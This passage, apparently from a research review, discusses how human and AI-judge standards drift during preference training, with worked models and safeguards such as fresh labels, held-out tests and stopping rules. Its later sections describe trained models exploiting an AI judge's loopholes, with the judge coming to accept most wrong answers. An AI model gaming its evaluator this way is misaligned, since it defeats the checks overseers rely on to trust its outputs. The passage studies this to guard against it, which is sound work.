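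Human raters may change their standards over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. They fitted an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new AI-written ideas for the second session. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale. However, each scientist also rated one unchanged human-written idea in both sessions, and its average score rose by 0.44 points. The improvement in the AI-written ideas disappeared once the researchers subtracted that rise.

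The evidence that the scientists' standards moved is weak. The 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant, and individual ratings were so noisy that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would be clear evidence that one person had changed their mind. There was also no detectable change in how much the scientists valued qualities such as originality and clarity. The study is more useful as a demonstration of method, since without the unchanged idea the researchers could have mistaken a general rise in scores for an improvement in the AI system.

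### People who move towards the AI

People's standards may also change because of the AI they use. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes "criteria drift", in which people revise their standards as they work with a model's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about.

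Wei and colleagues model what happens when users choose between a model's answers and the next model trains only on their choices. Suppose a share p of answers is gentle and the rest are blunt. If people shown one of each pick the gentle one with probability q, their formula for pairs gives

p(next) = p + 2p(1 − p)(q − ½).

With q at 60%, gentle answers grow from 50% of all answers to 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. Blunt answers almost disappear, although people would still pick them 40% of the time. If half of each round's training data came from a fixed, even mix of gentle and blunt answers, the gentle share would settle at about 55%.

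This happens even if nobody's preferences change. Wei and colleagues then let users' preferences move a little towards the model's average answer in each round. They prove that a style with a big enough early lead takes over completely, and that users come to prefer it. If enough outside data is added, the system instead reaches the same final state wherever it started.

A test that compares an AI with people's current values can miss drift if those values are moving towards the AI's. Suppose human labels supply half of the signal, the AI adds a bias of one point per round, and people close a tenth of the remaining gap between rounds. The measured gap settles at about 0.8 points, which looks safe. But people move by about 0.09 points each round, so after 100 rounds they have moved about nine points in the direction of the AI's bias.

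Evidence that this drift happens at scale is limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and found that the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions. The paper describes this as partial support for its hypothesis that feedback between people and AI can entrench false beliefs. However, conversations could have become less varied for other reasons, and some changes of mind are for the better. For example, someone who stops preferring blunt criticism after seeing good gentle criticism may have learned something.

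### Safeguards

Fresh human labels in each round are the best-supported safeguard against drift, but how a developer uses them matters more than their weight. Adding 500 fresh labels to a pool of 50,000 AI labels barely slows the drift. If the developer instead uses the 500 labels to measure the AI judge's current bias and subtract it, as prediction-powered inference does, errors from earlier rounds do not carry over. The corrected preference rate is then about as precise in the fiftieth round as in the first, provided the labels cover a random sample of the current model's answers and record people's own judgements rather than an AI's.

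Held-out human tests, whose labels never enter training, can catch problems that the correction misses. They should compare each new model with the first version as well as the previous one. Suppose the true approval rate for a model's answers starts around 50% and falls by one percentage point per round, and 400 people each judge one answer in every round. The difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a one-point drop will not stand out, but the ten-point drop from the first version after ten rounds will be fairly clear. Developers also need to replace some test items regularly, because repeatedly choosing the best-scoring version gradually fits the models to the test.

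Some items should stay the same, however. If the same people rate a few old answers in every round, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, any change in their ratings must come from the people or the test conditions, because the answers haven't changed. These repeated items could reveal whether people's ratings are slowly moving towards the AI's, which ordinary tests miss. They can't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons, so it would help to ask some of them why.

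Weights need rechecking whenever the judge or the model it judges changes. In Zhou's experiment, the judge initially accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. The evidence from one acceptance is the logarithm of the ratio between these rates, or 0.39. After training, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones, so the evidence fell to 0.06. A developer who kept the original weight would have given the judge's approval more than six times the influence the new rates justified. Retesting the judge on the old model's answers would not have revealed this, because the judge had not become worse at marking those.

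Developers could use the measure in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* as a stopping rule to decide when to end a round or discard it. Every ten training steps, the researchers check 200 outputs for a given type of wrong answer that the judge accepts. They say exploitation has begun when the rate is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two checks in a row. Requiring two checks is sensible because, if the starting rate is 10%, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about three points, so a single high reading could be chance. Stopping early is also safer than trying to repair the model later, because the damaged models in Wolf and colleagues' experiments recovered poorly.

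This rule requires known correct answers, so it works for maths or for the law on driving after a seizure. For questions of value, a developer could stop training when a representative panel's approval falls by a set amount while the AI judge's scores keep rising. The developer should choose that amount before training starts, because once there is a promising new model, people may want to defend it.
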